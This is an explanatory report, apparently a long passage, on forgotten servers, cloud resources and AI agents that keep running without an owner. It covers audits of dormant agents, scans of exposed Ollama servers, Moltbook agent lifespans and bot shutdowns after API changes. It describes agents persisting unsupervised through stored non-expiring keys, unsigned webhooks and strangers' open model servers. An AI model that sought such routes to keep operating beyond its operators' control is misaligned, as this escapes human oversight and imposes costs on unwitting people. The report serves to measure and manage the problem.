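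The software behind both studies took readings every five minutes and grouped them into 15-minute intervals. A server counted as active if at least 5% of the intervals showed signs of activity, such as network traffic or processor use. It was idle if fewer did, and comatose if none did. Koomey and Taylor say six months contains 5,760 intervals, but that many cover only 60 days, and six months contains about 17,500. If the software checked only 60 days, some of the "comatose" servers may have been running jobs only once a quarter.

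The radio collector's agent would pass this test easily. It wakes every half hour, so it would produce network traffic in about half of the intervals. An agent that woke once a day would produce traffic in about 1% of them and count as idle. An audit of comatose servers would find either agent's server only after the agent had stopped and the server had kept running.

### Ten million servers and $30 billion

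Koomey and Taylor also estimated the number of comatose servers worldwide. They took 30% of the 35 million servers that the research firm IDC had counted in 2012, which is 10.5 million, and rounded it down to 10 million. Anthesis' *30% of Servers Are Sitting Comatose According to Research Findings* (2015) multiplied this by an assumed price of $3,000 per server to get $30 billion, which is roughly what the machines would have cost to buy, excluding buildings and electricity. With the later share of 25%, the same calculation gives 8.75 million servers and about $26 billion.

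The 30% figure is a weak basis for this calculation because all the data came from North American customers of TSO Logic, a company whose software finds idle servers. The share would be too high if customers bought the software because they suspected a problem, and too low if they were unusually careful about waste.

The first study's 4,000 servers also amount to a sample of only five organisations' habits, because servers in one building share the same managers and practices. If the servers had been independent random draws, the margin of error would have been about 1.4 percentage points either way. Because of this clustering, the seven new facilities came in 7 points lower. At the time, Koomey's *Our latest research on comatose servers* made the 10 million figure conditional on the finding holding up in larger samples.

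The share of unused servers at ordinary companies probably doesn't apply to every server in the world. *The Case of the Zombie Servers*, by the American environmental group NRDC, contrasts the efficient data centres of big internet companies with the wasteful ones of many smaller operators. An earlier estimate by the software company 1E was less than half as large, at 4.7 million unused servers out of 44 million, according to *Performance Provisioning and Energy Efficiency in Cloud and Distributed Computing Systems* (2014).

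For abandoned agents, the worldwide total matters less than how long each machine stays on, which a snapshot can't show directly. In a steady state, the share of servers that are comatose equals the share that become comatose each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay that way. A 30% share would mean an average of three years if 10% of a company's servers became comatose each year, but only one year if 30% did. Neither study measured the yearly rate. Paul Nally, a director at the bank Barclays, warned colleagues in the industry about leaving a server to stagnate for five or six years, which suggests that three years is realistic for some machines.

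### Why idle machines stay on

Often nobody knows who owns a server. Sun Life, a Canadian insurer, had two university students spend three months comparing the servers on the floor with the company's records. Even then the data were only about 80% accurate, and Sun Life's Rocco Alonzi told the Uptime Institute's 2013 symposium that his team had to drag people to a cabinet and ask what the machines in it were doing. Microsoft's engineers also had a poor inventory and couldn't always tell who owned a server, according to the company's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management*.

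Asking the owner doesn't settle whether a server is still needed. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015) reports that owners typically said they needed the server, and describes some of this behavior as "asset hoarding".

Technicians are also afraid to switch off an unknown server because doing so may stop something important, such as a payment system, and leaving it on adds only a little to a large bill. Removing a server is also a lot of work, because someone has to wipe the disks, reclaim the network addresses and dispose of the hardware. Alonzi thought leaving the machine on was much easier for everyone.

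IT staff could identify unused servers, but the data centre's power bill usually comes out of the facilities department's budget, and facilities staff can't tell which servers are still needed. Ken Brill, the Uptime Institute's founder, used to warn that "nobody gets promoted for going around in the data center and unplugging servers".

The radio collector's household is much simpler than an insurance company, but it has an extreme version of the first of these problems, because the only person who knew about the server is dead. His sister could be afraid of breaking something too, if she found a charge from a hosting company and wondered whether the family's email depended on it.

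### What happened when companies looked

Sun Life switched off about 400 servers after its search. NBC Universal removed 1,090, or 29% of its equipment. Barclays removed 5,515 in 2012 and another 9,124 the next year, and CIO reported that the second batch would have added $4.5 million to its power bill.

Most of these figures come from a contest that the Uptime Institute ran to encourage removals, so they describe companies that had large removals to report. They also combine idle servers with old ones that were due for replacement. AOL removed 14,805 of its 33,103 servers in 2014, which FacilitiesNet describes as a 45% turnover rate, but this doesn't mean that 45% of AOL's servers were idle.

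Many companies used what engineers call a scream test to confirm that a machine was unused. At TD Bank, staff who couldn't find a server's owner pulled out its network cable and waited to see who called. Microsoft did this in four stages, usually a week each. First, anyone who logged in saw a message asking them to contact the IT department. Then the server restarted every four hours. In the third week the team disabled all the server's services, and in the fourth the team asked for permission to remove the machine.

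Microsoft put 15,000 little-used servers through this process in seven months and got a response for 98% of them within 30 days, leaving about 300 with no answer. The programme removed 7,000 servers and moved more than 6,000 to the cloud. If all the removals came from the 15,000, fewer than half of the machines that looked unused were dispensable.

The 98% is encouraging for servers whose owners still exist, but it measures how quickly those owners responded once Microsoft had begun to interfere with their machines. Until then, they had done nothing about them. A scream test on the collector's server would also be misleading, because a seller in Ohio might notice that the emails had stopped but wouldn't know which machine had sent them or whom to call.

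There is little public information on what these searches broke. Nally admitted that Barclays had caused outages by switching off the wrong equipment, but he didn't say how many or how serious they were. Even if nobody complains during a four-week scream test, someone may still need the server once a year. Microsoft exempted known cases of this, such as backup machines kept for disasters.

### After the move to the cloud

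Renting computers from a cloud company removes some of these obstacles. The provider lists every machine and charges the customer for each one, so the cost is no longer hidden in a building's electricity bill. Deleting a virtual machine takes minutes and leaves no hardware to recycle. Microsoft's engineers found unused machines easier to manage after moving to the cloud, but they still review them every six months. In one pilot, a team cut 233 cloud resources and saved more than $15,000 a month, or about $64 per resource, an amount a large company can easily overlook.

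It is unclear whether companies now forget a smaller share of their machines. The virtual machines in Koomey and Taylor's second study were comatose about as often as the physical servers, but they ran in the companies' own data centres. More recent figures come mostly from firms that sell cloud management tools: Orca Security's *2025 State of Cloud Security Report* (2025), a survey by Flexera (2026), and usage data from Cast AI (2026).

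| Vendor | What it measured | Result | Why this isn't a count of forgotten machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca Security | Cloud assets with an unsupported operating system or no security updates for 180 days | 32% | A server in heavy use can lack updates |
| Flexera | Share of cloud spending wasted | 29% | It includes machines that are in use but too large |
| Cast AI | Average processor use in customers' clusters (groups of linked machines) | 8%, or 5% for GPUs | A low average can come from oversized machines |

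Flexera's figure is an estimate, not a measurement, based on 753 respondents' guesses about how much they had wasted, according to TechInformed. It rose in 2026 for the first time in five years, and Flexera blames AI workloads, whose costs are hard to predict.

Researchers outside this market have better data but asked a different question. *Coach* (2025) uses records of more than a million virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud and describes low use as ubiquitous. Its records cover only two weeks, which is too short to show that a machine has done nothing for six months. The 32%, 29% and old 30% figures therefore measure different things, and their similarity is a coincidence.

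There is better evidence that many cloud resources are forgotten. Google groups a customer's cloud resources into projects, and *Introducing Unattended Project Recommender* (Melnyk and Inamov, 2021) says Google often found organisations with thousands of unattended ones. Typically, a test had ended, a plan had been cancelled or the owner had changed jobs, much as happens with a company's dormant AI agents. The sports retailer Decathlon deleted 775 projects after a trial of Google's detection tool, and "no one complained". This comes from a product announcement, which is unlikely to have featured a customer whose website went down as a result. Deleted projects can also be restored for 30 days, though some data may be missing.

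Individuals also forget cloud machines. *Teaching Cloud Infrastructure and Scalable Application Deployment* (2024) describes a university course in which a few students left resources running after the end of term and then saw the charges on their own credit cards. The staff got AWS to waive the charges and shut the machines down. If an operator dies, the bank doesn't have the reason these students had to read the card statements.

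### Busy machines without an owner

Nearly all of this evidence concerns machines that did little or nothing, inside organisations that still existed. It shows that organisations can keep paying for at least six months, and probably for years, when nobody checks what the money buys. It can't show how long an active program would go unnoticed. An agent that writes to strangers could be noticed sooner than an idle server, because it gives them a reason to complain. But its traffic could also hide it for longer by making its server look useful, so that a search for idle machines would pass over it.

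Google Cloud's *Unattended project recommender* describes a tool that flags a project for deletion if usage has been low for 30 days and no access tokens have been used for 180 days. If usage is high but every owner has left the company or been inactive on the project for 90 days, the tool recommends assigning a new owner. An agent that kept working after its creator resigned could fall into this second group.

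Google's documentation doesn't include a count of such busy, ownerless projects. In organisations with more than 50 projects, the tool defines low usage as roughly the bottom 10%, so the number of projects it flags for deletion wouldn't measure how many had been abandoned either. Somebody also has to read the recommendations. In a company, an administrator can see them for every project, but if the radio collector had used Google's cloud through a personal account, only he would have had access to the recommendation.

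## Audits and internet scans of unattended AI systems

Security companies have started searching their customers' systems for forgotten AI agents, much as auditors searched data centres for comatose servers. Other researchers have scanned the internet for machines that run language models. Both methods produce large counts, but most of the agents in the best-known audit had stopped running, and the machines in the largest scan weren't agents.

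### Agents that have stopped running

Arrakis Security, an Israeli start-up, examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks for its *2026 Autonomous Agents Threat Report*. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180. Arrakis counted from each agent's last recorded run, so it could identify agents that had been idle for longer than the 12-week study.

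Some of these agents were only idle between jobs. An agent that prepares a quarterly report runs about every 91 days, so on a random day there is a 34% chance that its last run was more than 60 days ago. But quarterly agents would have to make up 29% of the sample to account for even 10 of the 76 percentage points, and they would not normally go 180 days without a run. The 44% is therefore a better estimate of how many agents had fallen out of use, although it still includes any that run once a year or respond only to rare events.

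Of the agents that had been idle for at least 60 days, 58% had been idle for at least 180, and nobody had disabled them. A snapshot exaggerates how long idle agents stay enabled, because it is likely to miss agents removed after a few idle weeks. Still, a company has less reason to remove an idle agent than an idle server, because an idle agent makes no model calls and so may add nothing to the bill.

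About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook, a web address that starts the agent when it receives a request, without requiring proof of who sent it. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could start the agent. Nearly a fifth of all enabled agents were therefore both dormant and possible to start from outside the company. Once started, such an agent would have whatever access its stored credentials allowed.

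Arrakis also found that 19% of agents used keys or tokens that never expire and are stored directly in the agent's settings. An abandoned agent could keep using such a key until somebody revoked it or the service changed or closed.

Arrakis sells a remedy for the problem it measured. CTech's *Former Palantir and Torq veterans raise $8 million Seed* reports that the company has about 20 employees and is building a platform that finds a customer's agents, monitors them and can revoke their permissions. Arrakis's customers may not be typical of other companies, a limitation that also applies to the counts of comatose servers. The headline of the press release, Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026), leaves out that the figure comes from one vendor's customers.

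A more basic limitation is that the audit looked for inactivity, so it provides limited evidence about abandoned agents that keep running. The radio collector's agent runs every half hour. If an employee had built it at work and then left, the audit would have counted it among the 24% of agents that had run recently, and its run history would look no different from that of an agent with an attentive owner.

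### Chatbots that nobody used

Employees can set up assistants inside products such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot and connect them to their company's documents or software. According to Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse*, 65.4% of these "agentic chatbots" in its customers' systems had not been used since they were created, but still had active access to company systems. Token Security, like Arrakis, sells protection for agents.

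The figure is probably high because agents take so little effort to make. Someone in sales can set up a chatbot without writing any code, try it out and forget about it. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, says many organisations treat agents as "disposable productivity experiments".

An unused chatbot does nothing until a person types something, so it is a poor model for the collector's agent. But 28.8% of the agentic chatbots were open to everyone in the organisation, so a colleague could start one long after its creator had left. Of those connected to external tools, 41% could change data as well as read it.

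### How an agent loses its owner

Companies close a departing employee's accounts, but an agent often has its own credentials. Suppose a sales analyst builds an agent that updates customer records every night. She creates a key in the customer database and pastes it into the agent's settings. When she leaves, the IT department disables her account in the company's central directory. The database checks only whether the agent's key is valid, not whether her account is active, so the agent still updates the records that night.

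Obsidian Security's *Orphaned and Unsanctioned AI Agents* (2026) discusses agents whose creators have left the company, focusing on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, two products for building agents without code. These agents may run on their creators' credentials, which often remain valid after the company disables the creator's account. Obsidian, which sells agent security, writes that Copilot Studio would still list such an agent as active three months later because the platform cannot detect that the creator has left.

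The IT department may also have no list of which accounts to close. Orchid Security, a vendor of identity software, found that 67% of non-human accounts are created inside individual applications, where central identity systems have no record of them, according to Global Cybersecurity Network's *Two-Thirds of Nonhuman Accounts Are Unseen and Unmanaged* (2026).

Whether an agent keeps running after its creator leaves depends largely on whose credentials it uses. Token Security found that 68.6% of its customers' agents ran on employees' computers and used those employees' logins. Most of these should stop when the employee returns the laptop and the company closes the account. A chatbot with a key stored in its settings can keep running, and 51% of the agentic chatbots' external actions relied on such keys. Agents on a company's cloud servers are the most likely to keep running, because they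 usually have their own accounts and start on a schedule or when a message arrives.

An orphaned agent may also have many users. In what Obsidian calls maker mode, an agent acts with its creator's permissions no matter who uses it. If the creator was a Salesforce administrator, a colleague with no Salesforce account could ask the agent for customer records and get them. That colleague would soon notice if the agent stopped, but might never learn that its owner had left.

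Obsidian reports that one company found 377 Copilot agents it hadn't known about, and that another had 2,500 agents before it began an inventory. Obsidian doesn't report how many of these agents were made by people who had since left.

### Surveys about ownership

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, surveyed IT and security staff about agents twice in January 2026. Two vendors, Token Security and the identity company Aembit, each paid for one survey and helped write its questions. In the Token Security survey, 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). In the Aembit survey, 9% of 228 respondents said that no one clearly owned decisions about agents' access (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*).

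In a survey described in BriefGlance's *AI's Silent Threat*, a much higher share, 51%, reported that no single person or team clearly owned the credentials that AI systems use. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Baron asked which department was mainly responsible for agents' access, and 28% of respondents named security, which they could do without knowing who looks after any particular agent.

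Secondhand figures in The Executive Brief's *42% of leaders hide AI use* suggest a similar gap. According to these figures, 85% of IT professionals believe every agent has a named owner, but only 42% say ownership is clear. Some named owners may also have left the organization.

ISACA, a professional association that includes IT auditors and doesn't sell agent security, published *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* in 2026. In the poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought they could do it within an hour. This is only indirect evidence about ownership, because a company that can't quickly stop an agent may still know who owns it.

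These surveys count respondents or their organisations. A company with three agents counts as much as one with 3,000, so even reliable answers from every company wouldn't show what share of agents have a named owner.

### A scan of self-hosted models

An internet scan can cover individuals as well as companies without their cooperation. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the scanning company Censys to look for machines running Ollama, a free program that runs language models on a user's own hardware. By default, Ollama answers only requests from the same machine, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries over 293 days.

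| Times the scan saw a machine | Share of machines | Share of observations | Average observations per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 36% | Less than 1% | 1 |
| 2 to 100 | 51% | About 23% | About 19 |
| More than 100 | 13% | About 76% | About 240 |

The middle row and the averages can be calculated from the published totals. The bottom row contains about 23,000 machines, which SentinelLABS describes as a persistent core. It also identified a group of 5,000 capable machines that were available 87% of the time on average.

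The machines in the top row didn't necessarily shut down. Some owners may have noticed the mistake and blocked outside access but kept using the machine. Scans also usually identify machines by internet address, and many home connections sometimes change address, so one machine could appear as several short-lived ones. This could matter a good deal, because 56% of the machines were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers.

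An exposed model server waits for a request, runs the model and returns the result. It isn't an agent, because it supplies only one of the six things an agent needs, model access. More than 48% of the machines advertised tool calling, meaning the model can generate a request for an action such as a web search or a database query. To run an agent, a machine would also need software to carry out those actions and something to start the process, such as a heartbeat.

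A server that is available 87% of the time may also belong to someone who checks it every morning. The average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year, and somebody has to install each model. This suggests that not all of the servers had been forgotten, though part of the rise could have come from new machines that started with more models.

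These servers could still help somebody else's abandoned agent keep running. SentinelLABS warns that strangers can use an exposed machine without logging in or paying, while its owner covers the electricity. An agent set up to use one could make model calls without a provider account or a working payment card. It would lose access when the owner closed the machine to outsiders or switched it off, and the owner might never know the agent had existed.

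SentinelLABS couldn't classify 16% of the machines by one method and 19% by another, and describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. But both methods classify the network a machine is on, such as a home internet provider or a large cloud company, and knowing that a machine is on a home connection doesn't identify the person who runs it. The researchers may therefore have been unable to name the operators of far more than 19% of the machines, though many of those operators could still be present.

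### What the two methods miss

An auditor inside a company can see when an agent last ran, which credentials it uses and often who created it. Obsidian recommends comparing the creators with a list of current employees, which would reveal many orphaned agents. But a vendor can examine only the systems of companies that give it access, and those companies are mostly its customers.

A scan covers far more of the internet than an audit, but it detects only machines that answer requests from outside. The radio collector's agent reads listings, sends email and calls a model provider, all through connections it starts itself. It doesn't run Ollama, so SentinelLABS would not have found it. No auditor would have found it either, because the collector rented the server privately.

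The published percentages can't be combined to fill this gap. Arrakis's 76%, for example, is a rate for idle company agents, so it can't be applied to the 175,108 Ollama machines, which were model servers answering requests. To count abandoned agents in even one company, an auditor would have to establish that each agent could still act, that its creator had gone and that nobody else had taken it over. Records can often show the first two. To check the third, somebody would have to send a message about the agent and wait for a reply, as Microsoft's engineers did with little-used servers.

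## Tracking agents on Moltbook for eight months

Researchers can follow AI agents over time on Moltbook, a discussion site for agents that is modelled on Reddit and launched in late January 2026. Every post and comment shows an account name and a time, so researchers can see when each account first and last posted or commented. By contrast, audits of company agents cover a single point in time, and the machines in SentinelLABS's long scan weren't agents.

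*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent takes part in Moltbook. Its owner installs a skill, a file of instructions that tells the agent to add Moltbook to the checklist it reads at each heartbeat. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a second instruction file from Moltbook's server and follows it. It checks the feed and may comment or write a post. A person has to verify each new agent once, by email and with a post on X. After that, the routine doesn't need the owner. If the radio collector had signed his agent up, it could have gone on posting after his death.

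### Minutes or months

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reports the shortest lifespans. It tracked 15,082 accounts from 28 January to 8 February and measured the time between each account's first and last visible action. The median was 2.48 minutes. 23.6% of accounts lasted a day, and 13.1% lasted three days.

The median is so low mainly because 46.3% of the accounts acted only once, which gives them a lifespan of zero. Among accounts that acted at least twice, about 44% lasted a day or more.

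Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked Moltbook for 40 days, until 9 March, and left out agents with fewer than five actions. They counted an agent as stopped if it had done nothing visible in the last two days, and by that measure 92.7% of the remaining 53,809 agents had stopped. Even an agent that posted once a week would have had a 71% chance of being counted as stopped.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the longest record, covering 27 January to 6 October. The researchers found 184,909 agents that had posted or commented at least once. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that. The researchers' software missed roughly 15% of new posts from June onwards, which is far too little to explain the fall.

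De Marzo and colleagues don't report individual lifespans, but their totals suggest that some agents lasted for months. By October, only a few tens of new agents appeared each day, but agents still published about 10,000 posts daily. If 10,000 agents were active in a week and 50 new ones arrived each day, more than 95% of the active agents would have joined before that week.

A small group of agents can last for months even when the median lifespan is minutes. *The Lobster Tank*, an online analysis of 41,068 agents over 23 days, found that 64.5% posted on only one day and 2.1% were active for 15 days or more, so an average lifespan would describe neither group well.

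### Why short studies give short lifespans

Price and colleagues found that the average lifespan of accounts fell from 85 hours for the earliest arrivals to 0.7 hours for the latest. Later arrivals may have been less persistent, but the study also followed them for less time. An account that joined on 7 February couldn't have a recorded lifespan of three days, even if it is still posting now, because the study ended on 8 February.

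Statisticians correct for this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which calculates the chance of surviving each period using only the subjects still under observation, then multiplies those chances. Suppose researchers observe 100 agents for ten days and another 100, which arrived later, for only two. In each group, 20 stop within two days. Of the 80 early arrivals that remain, another 20 stop by day ten. The researchers have seen only 30% of the agents, 60 of 200, reach day ten. The method multiplies the 80% chance of surviving the first two days by the 75% chance of surviving the next eight, which gives 60%.

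Missing posts also make lifespans look shorter. If a study collects only one of an agent's ten posts, it records a lifespan of zero. Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts, while *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) covers 226,938 from a period only two days longer.

*GHAgentCI* (2026) applies the Kaplan–Meier method to software projects that run coding agents automatically. It estimates that 10% of projects remove these agents within a month, 20% within three months and 44% within a year. A project counts as keeping its agents until someone deletes the file that launches them, so a removal shows that the project still has a maintainer. An abandoned project would probably keep the file and still be counted as keeping its agents.

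Removals also came in groups. In one case, 32 related projects stopped using agents on the same day, presumably because of a single decision. Moltbook's figures could be affected in the same way, because dozens of agents might go silent together if one person lost interest. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 each. Only about 12% of the registered agents ever posted or commented, so most accounts left no activity to study.

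### What silence means

An account may go silent because its agent has stopped running or the money for model calls has run out. The owner may also have removed the Moltbook skill but kept using the agent for email, or the agent may still be checking the site every half hour and finding nothing to post. A dropout rate counts all of these as the same event, even though an agent whose owner removed the skill still had an operator.

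A security breach in Moltbook's first week was a rough test of which owners were paying attention. According to Li, the site shut down and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. An abandoned agent might have kept starting up, calling its model and failing to log in. On Moltbook, it would have looked the same as an agent that its owner had switched off.

Li identified 629 agents that posted at regular intervals early in the study. Of these, 474 (75%) posted nothing for the rest of the study, and Li suggests that many were experiments their owners had abandoned. But the study ended on 10 February, so these agents had been silent for only days.

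Li's account of the shutdown is also inconsistent. Li writes in one passage that agents that posted regularly needed their owners to reconnect them, and in another that they resumed without help. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are 68 hours apart. Price and colleagues recorded 7,899 posts on 2 February, in the middle of that period. The 75% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many owners had left.

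### Agents that kept posting

Some agents kept posting when hardly anyone was responding. *The Lobster Tank* counted 1,790 posts on 20 February and describes the site by then as "a ghost town of monologues". Its date for the collapse in comments, 5 February, is doubtful because Zerhoudi and colleagues found that comments peaked between 4 and 6 February, at 2.2 million in one day. But they also found that a week later agents published up to 148,897 posts a day and fewer than 10,000 comments.

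An agent with Moltbook on its checklist has no particular reason to stop visiting when nobody replies, although a person might give up. A lack of comments doesn't show that the owner has stopped reading, because nearly all the visible responses come from other agents and the public data don't record human readers.

Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate independent agents from human-directed ones. The test divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Li classes results below 0.5 as regular posting and attributes them to the heartbeat, and classes results above 1 as irregular posting and attributes them to a person stepping in. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15% were regular and 55% irregular.

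Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study. Many of these agents acted in bursts, with less than a second between actions, which suggests a script rather than a person. Regular timing doesn't reliably indicate abandonment either, since an owner can leave the schedule unchanged and still read every post.

In August 2026, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* checked the X accounts that people had used to verify 1,494 agents, each active in at least four different weeks. It could no longer find 213 of the accounts (14%) under their listed names. X had suspended some of them, or their owners had renamed or deleted them. An owner whose account is missing may not have abandoned their agent, but the only public link between the two is gone.

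The researchers then invited 285 owners to take a survey and received 53 valid responses. About two-thirds of them said they changed their agent's setup at least once a week, so those agents had operators. The survey covered only agents whose posts were unusually distinctive, and attentive owners were probably more likely to reply. The other 232 owners may simply have ignored a message from a stranger.

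One owner interviewed for the same study gave his agent no narrow task because he wanted to see what it would do "when I'm not involved", though he was still watching it.

### Instructions that change without the owner

Moltbook can change what agents do by editing the files they download. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of these files and found six changes during their study. They compared activity on the site before and after each change. The first, a limit on comments, had no visible effect. The table shows the other five.

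| Date in 2026 | Change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Agents should check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | The share of posts that received a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on what new agents may do in their first 24 hours | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum | Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
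| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes public, and looser rules on following other agents | Daily posts rose by 160% |
| About 1 March | A shorter checklist, with an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while" | Daily posts fell by 48% |

Not all of these effects came from agents obeying a file. The site can enforce a limit on new agents from its own server, whether or not they have read the file. The cryptocurrency result is also weaker than it looks, because cryptocurrency posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% of the forum's total. This implies that all posting there dropped by about 80% at the same time.

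The March change is better evidence, because an agent has to read an instruction not to post before it can follow it. But the researchers had only four days of data after the new version first appeared in the archive, and no comparison group still using the old file. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents carry out the steps on their checklist and mostly ignore general advice elsewhere in the files. But after the March version's checklist told agents to upvote comments they enjoyed, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

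These edits can change an abandoned agent's behaviour long after its owner has gone, as well as how long its money lasts. Going from a check every four hours to one every 30 minutes raises the number of checks from 6 a day to 48. If each check cost one cent, $10 of credit would last about 21 days instead of 167. Some agents may have kept the old interval, because the skill's instructions for joining included copying it into their own checklists.

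Moltbook could use the same mechanism to retire unattended agents, for example by adding a line to the file that instructs an agent to stop taking part if its owner hasn't logged in for 90 days. Anyone who took over the site's web address after its registration lapsed could also give the agents new instructions.

### Records that would separate abandonment from disuse

Private records could show whether an agent is abandoned or just unused, which public posts can't. Moltbook's server logs would show whether a silent agent was still checking the feed. The model provider would know whether the agent was still making calls, and whether those calls were failing because the credit had run out. Only logins, changes to settings and messages to the agent would show whether the owner was still involved.

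| Situation | Requests to Moltbook | Calls to the model | Signs of the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has switched the agent off | None | None | A login or command just before it stopped |
| The owner has removed the skill but still uses the agent | None | Continue | Continue |
| The money has run out | None | Refused | None needed |
| The agent is locked out and nobody is watching | Continue but fail | Continue | None |
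| The agent is posting and nobody is watching | Continue | Continue | None |
| The agent is posting and its owner is watching | Continue | Continue | Continue |

Payment records help only if they separate automatic payments from manual ones. An automatic top-up shows only that the card works, whereas someone who types in a new card number is evidently still there. None of these records would show an owner who reads an agent's posts without logging in or replying.

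No single company holds all of this information. Moltbook has the first column, the model provider has the second, and the third is spread across the host, the site and whatever app the owner uses to talk to the agent. But Moltbook could make a first count by itself by messaging every owner and, a month later, counting the agents that are still posting but whose owners haven't replied.

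## What happens to unattended bots when services, models and software change

An abandoned agent with a working payment card, a running server and plenty of credit can still stop because something it depends on has changed. Websites change their rules for automated accounts, model providers withdraw old models, and programmers replace software that older programs rely on. An operator would normally deal with such a change within a few weeks. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, changed the terms for every bot on the site, most of them simple scripts that posted automatically, and this provided a test of what happens when no operator responds.

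### Twitter closes its free API

Bots read and publish posts through Twitter's API. On 1 February 2023, Twitter announced that free access would end on 9 February (SiliconANGLE, *Twitter is closing free access to its API starting Feb. 9*, 2023). It postponed the deadline to 13 February (WIRED, *Twitter's API crackdown will hit more than just bots*, 2023), then postponed it again without setting a new date. On 29 March, Twitter published its new API tiers, and PC Watch reported that most of the old tiers would close within 30 days. Developers started losing access on 4 April (Engadget, *Twitter shut off its free API*).

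| Tier | Monthly price | What a bot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Publish 1,500 posts per app, but read almost nothing |
| Basic | $100 | Publish 3,000 posts per user and 50,000 per app, and read 10,000 |
| Pro (added later) | $5,000 | Access a million posts |
| Enterprise | From $42,000 | Whatever the contract allowed |

The limits for the first two tiers come from *New Twitter API Tiers* (2023), the Pro price from Social Media Today and the Enterprise price from Nieman Lab.

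A bot that posts a picture every hour publishes about 720 posts a month, so it would have fitted in the Free tier, but a person still had to sign it up. Techrights (2023), a technology news site, printed the suspension notice it received for one of its bots around 20 April. The notice told the owner to subscribe on Twitter's website, choose which apps to keep, and update the code to version 2 of the API. People who wanted the Free tier also had to explain what they would use it for, according to Gizmodo Australia. A bot whose maker had died would have stopped because nobody was there to subscribe, even though the subscription was free.

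Bots that answered people became harder to keep running than bots that only posted, because they have to read requests, which now costs at least $100 a month. Gizmodo described a popular bot of this kind, which took clean screenshots of tweets on request.

### Bots that lost access and bots whose makers quit

Cheap Bots, Done Quick let people create Twitter bots without running a server. Its closing message, dated 6 April 2023, read in part "8 years and 58440 bots" (Haslam, in *Twitter's free API is gone and apps are breaking as a result*). That total covers every bot over the life of the service, so probably far fewer were still posting that April.

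Twitter notified the service's maker that the service had lost access, and the bots it hosted all stopped together, whether or not their own makers were still watching them. The $100-a-month Basic tier would hardly have helped. If only a tenth of the 58,440 bots had still been active, its monthly limit of 50,000 posts per app would have allowed each bot fewer than nine posts a month.

Other makers chose to shut down their bots. Liberate Science had run bots since 2017 that announced new research papers. Its *Shutting down our preprint bots* (2023) gives several reasons for ending them, including the new charges, the number of people leaving Twitter, and replacement bots that volunteers had built on Mastodon, a rival network.

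Its bots had stopped posting on 13 February, 50 days before Twitter began cutting anyone off. A forgotten bot would have kept posting through February and March, because nobody was there to shut it down for a deadline that Twitter then missed. Bots with attentive makers were therefore more likely to stop during those weeks than forgotten ones.

The developer Dave Winer decided to do nothing about Twitter's API changes. In a post that *New Twitter API Tiers* quotes, he wrote, "If the API changes break my software, so be it." Someone watching his software could not have told whether he had chosen not to update it or had died.

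Companies with staff recovered fastest. Engadget reported that WordPress.com lost access to Twitter's API on 4 April but soon regained it, and that the publishing service Echobox found a workaround. On 2 May Twitter announced that verified government or publicly owned services could post weather alerts, transport updates and emergency notices for free. Some popular bots that posted animal pictures kept running until June, when Twitter suspended their access (Creative Collaboration's *Twitter is suspending API access for popular bots* (2023)).

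Spam bots also survived. ABC News' *Twitter is becoming a 'ghost town' of bots* describes accounts that were later recognizable as bots because they posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message. Closing the API doesn't necessarily stop a bot, because a program can operate an ordinary account through the website, as a person would.

Outsiders had little chance of counting the bots that stopped, because researchers had lost access as well. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) concludes that nobody can identify bots on X without the API, and reports that Twitter threatened to sue researchers who didn't delete their old data. Botometer, a free service from Indiana University, estimated how likely an account was to be automated. It ran a record 79,621 checks in January 2023, about 2,600 a day. According to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026), checks fell to about 520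 a day in June and to zero by early July. So some of the people most likely to notice an abandoned bot lost the means to do so within three months of the first cut-offs.

### Reddit, and X's second change

Reddit started charging for its API on 1 July 2023. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) traced 3,389 bots through an archive of the site. The number of new threads these bots started fell to nearly zero just after the change, partly recovered, then declined again through 2024 and 2025. The recovery may mean some makers came back to fix their bots, but the published figures are totals and don't show which bots returned.

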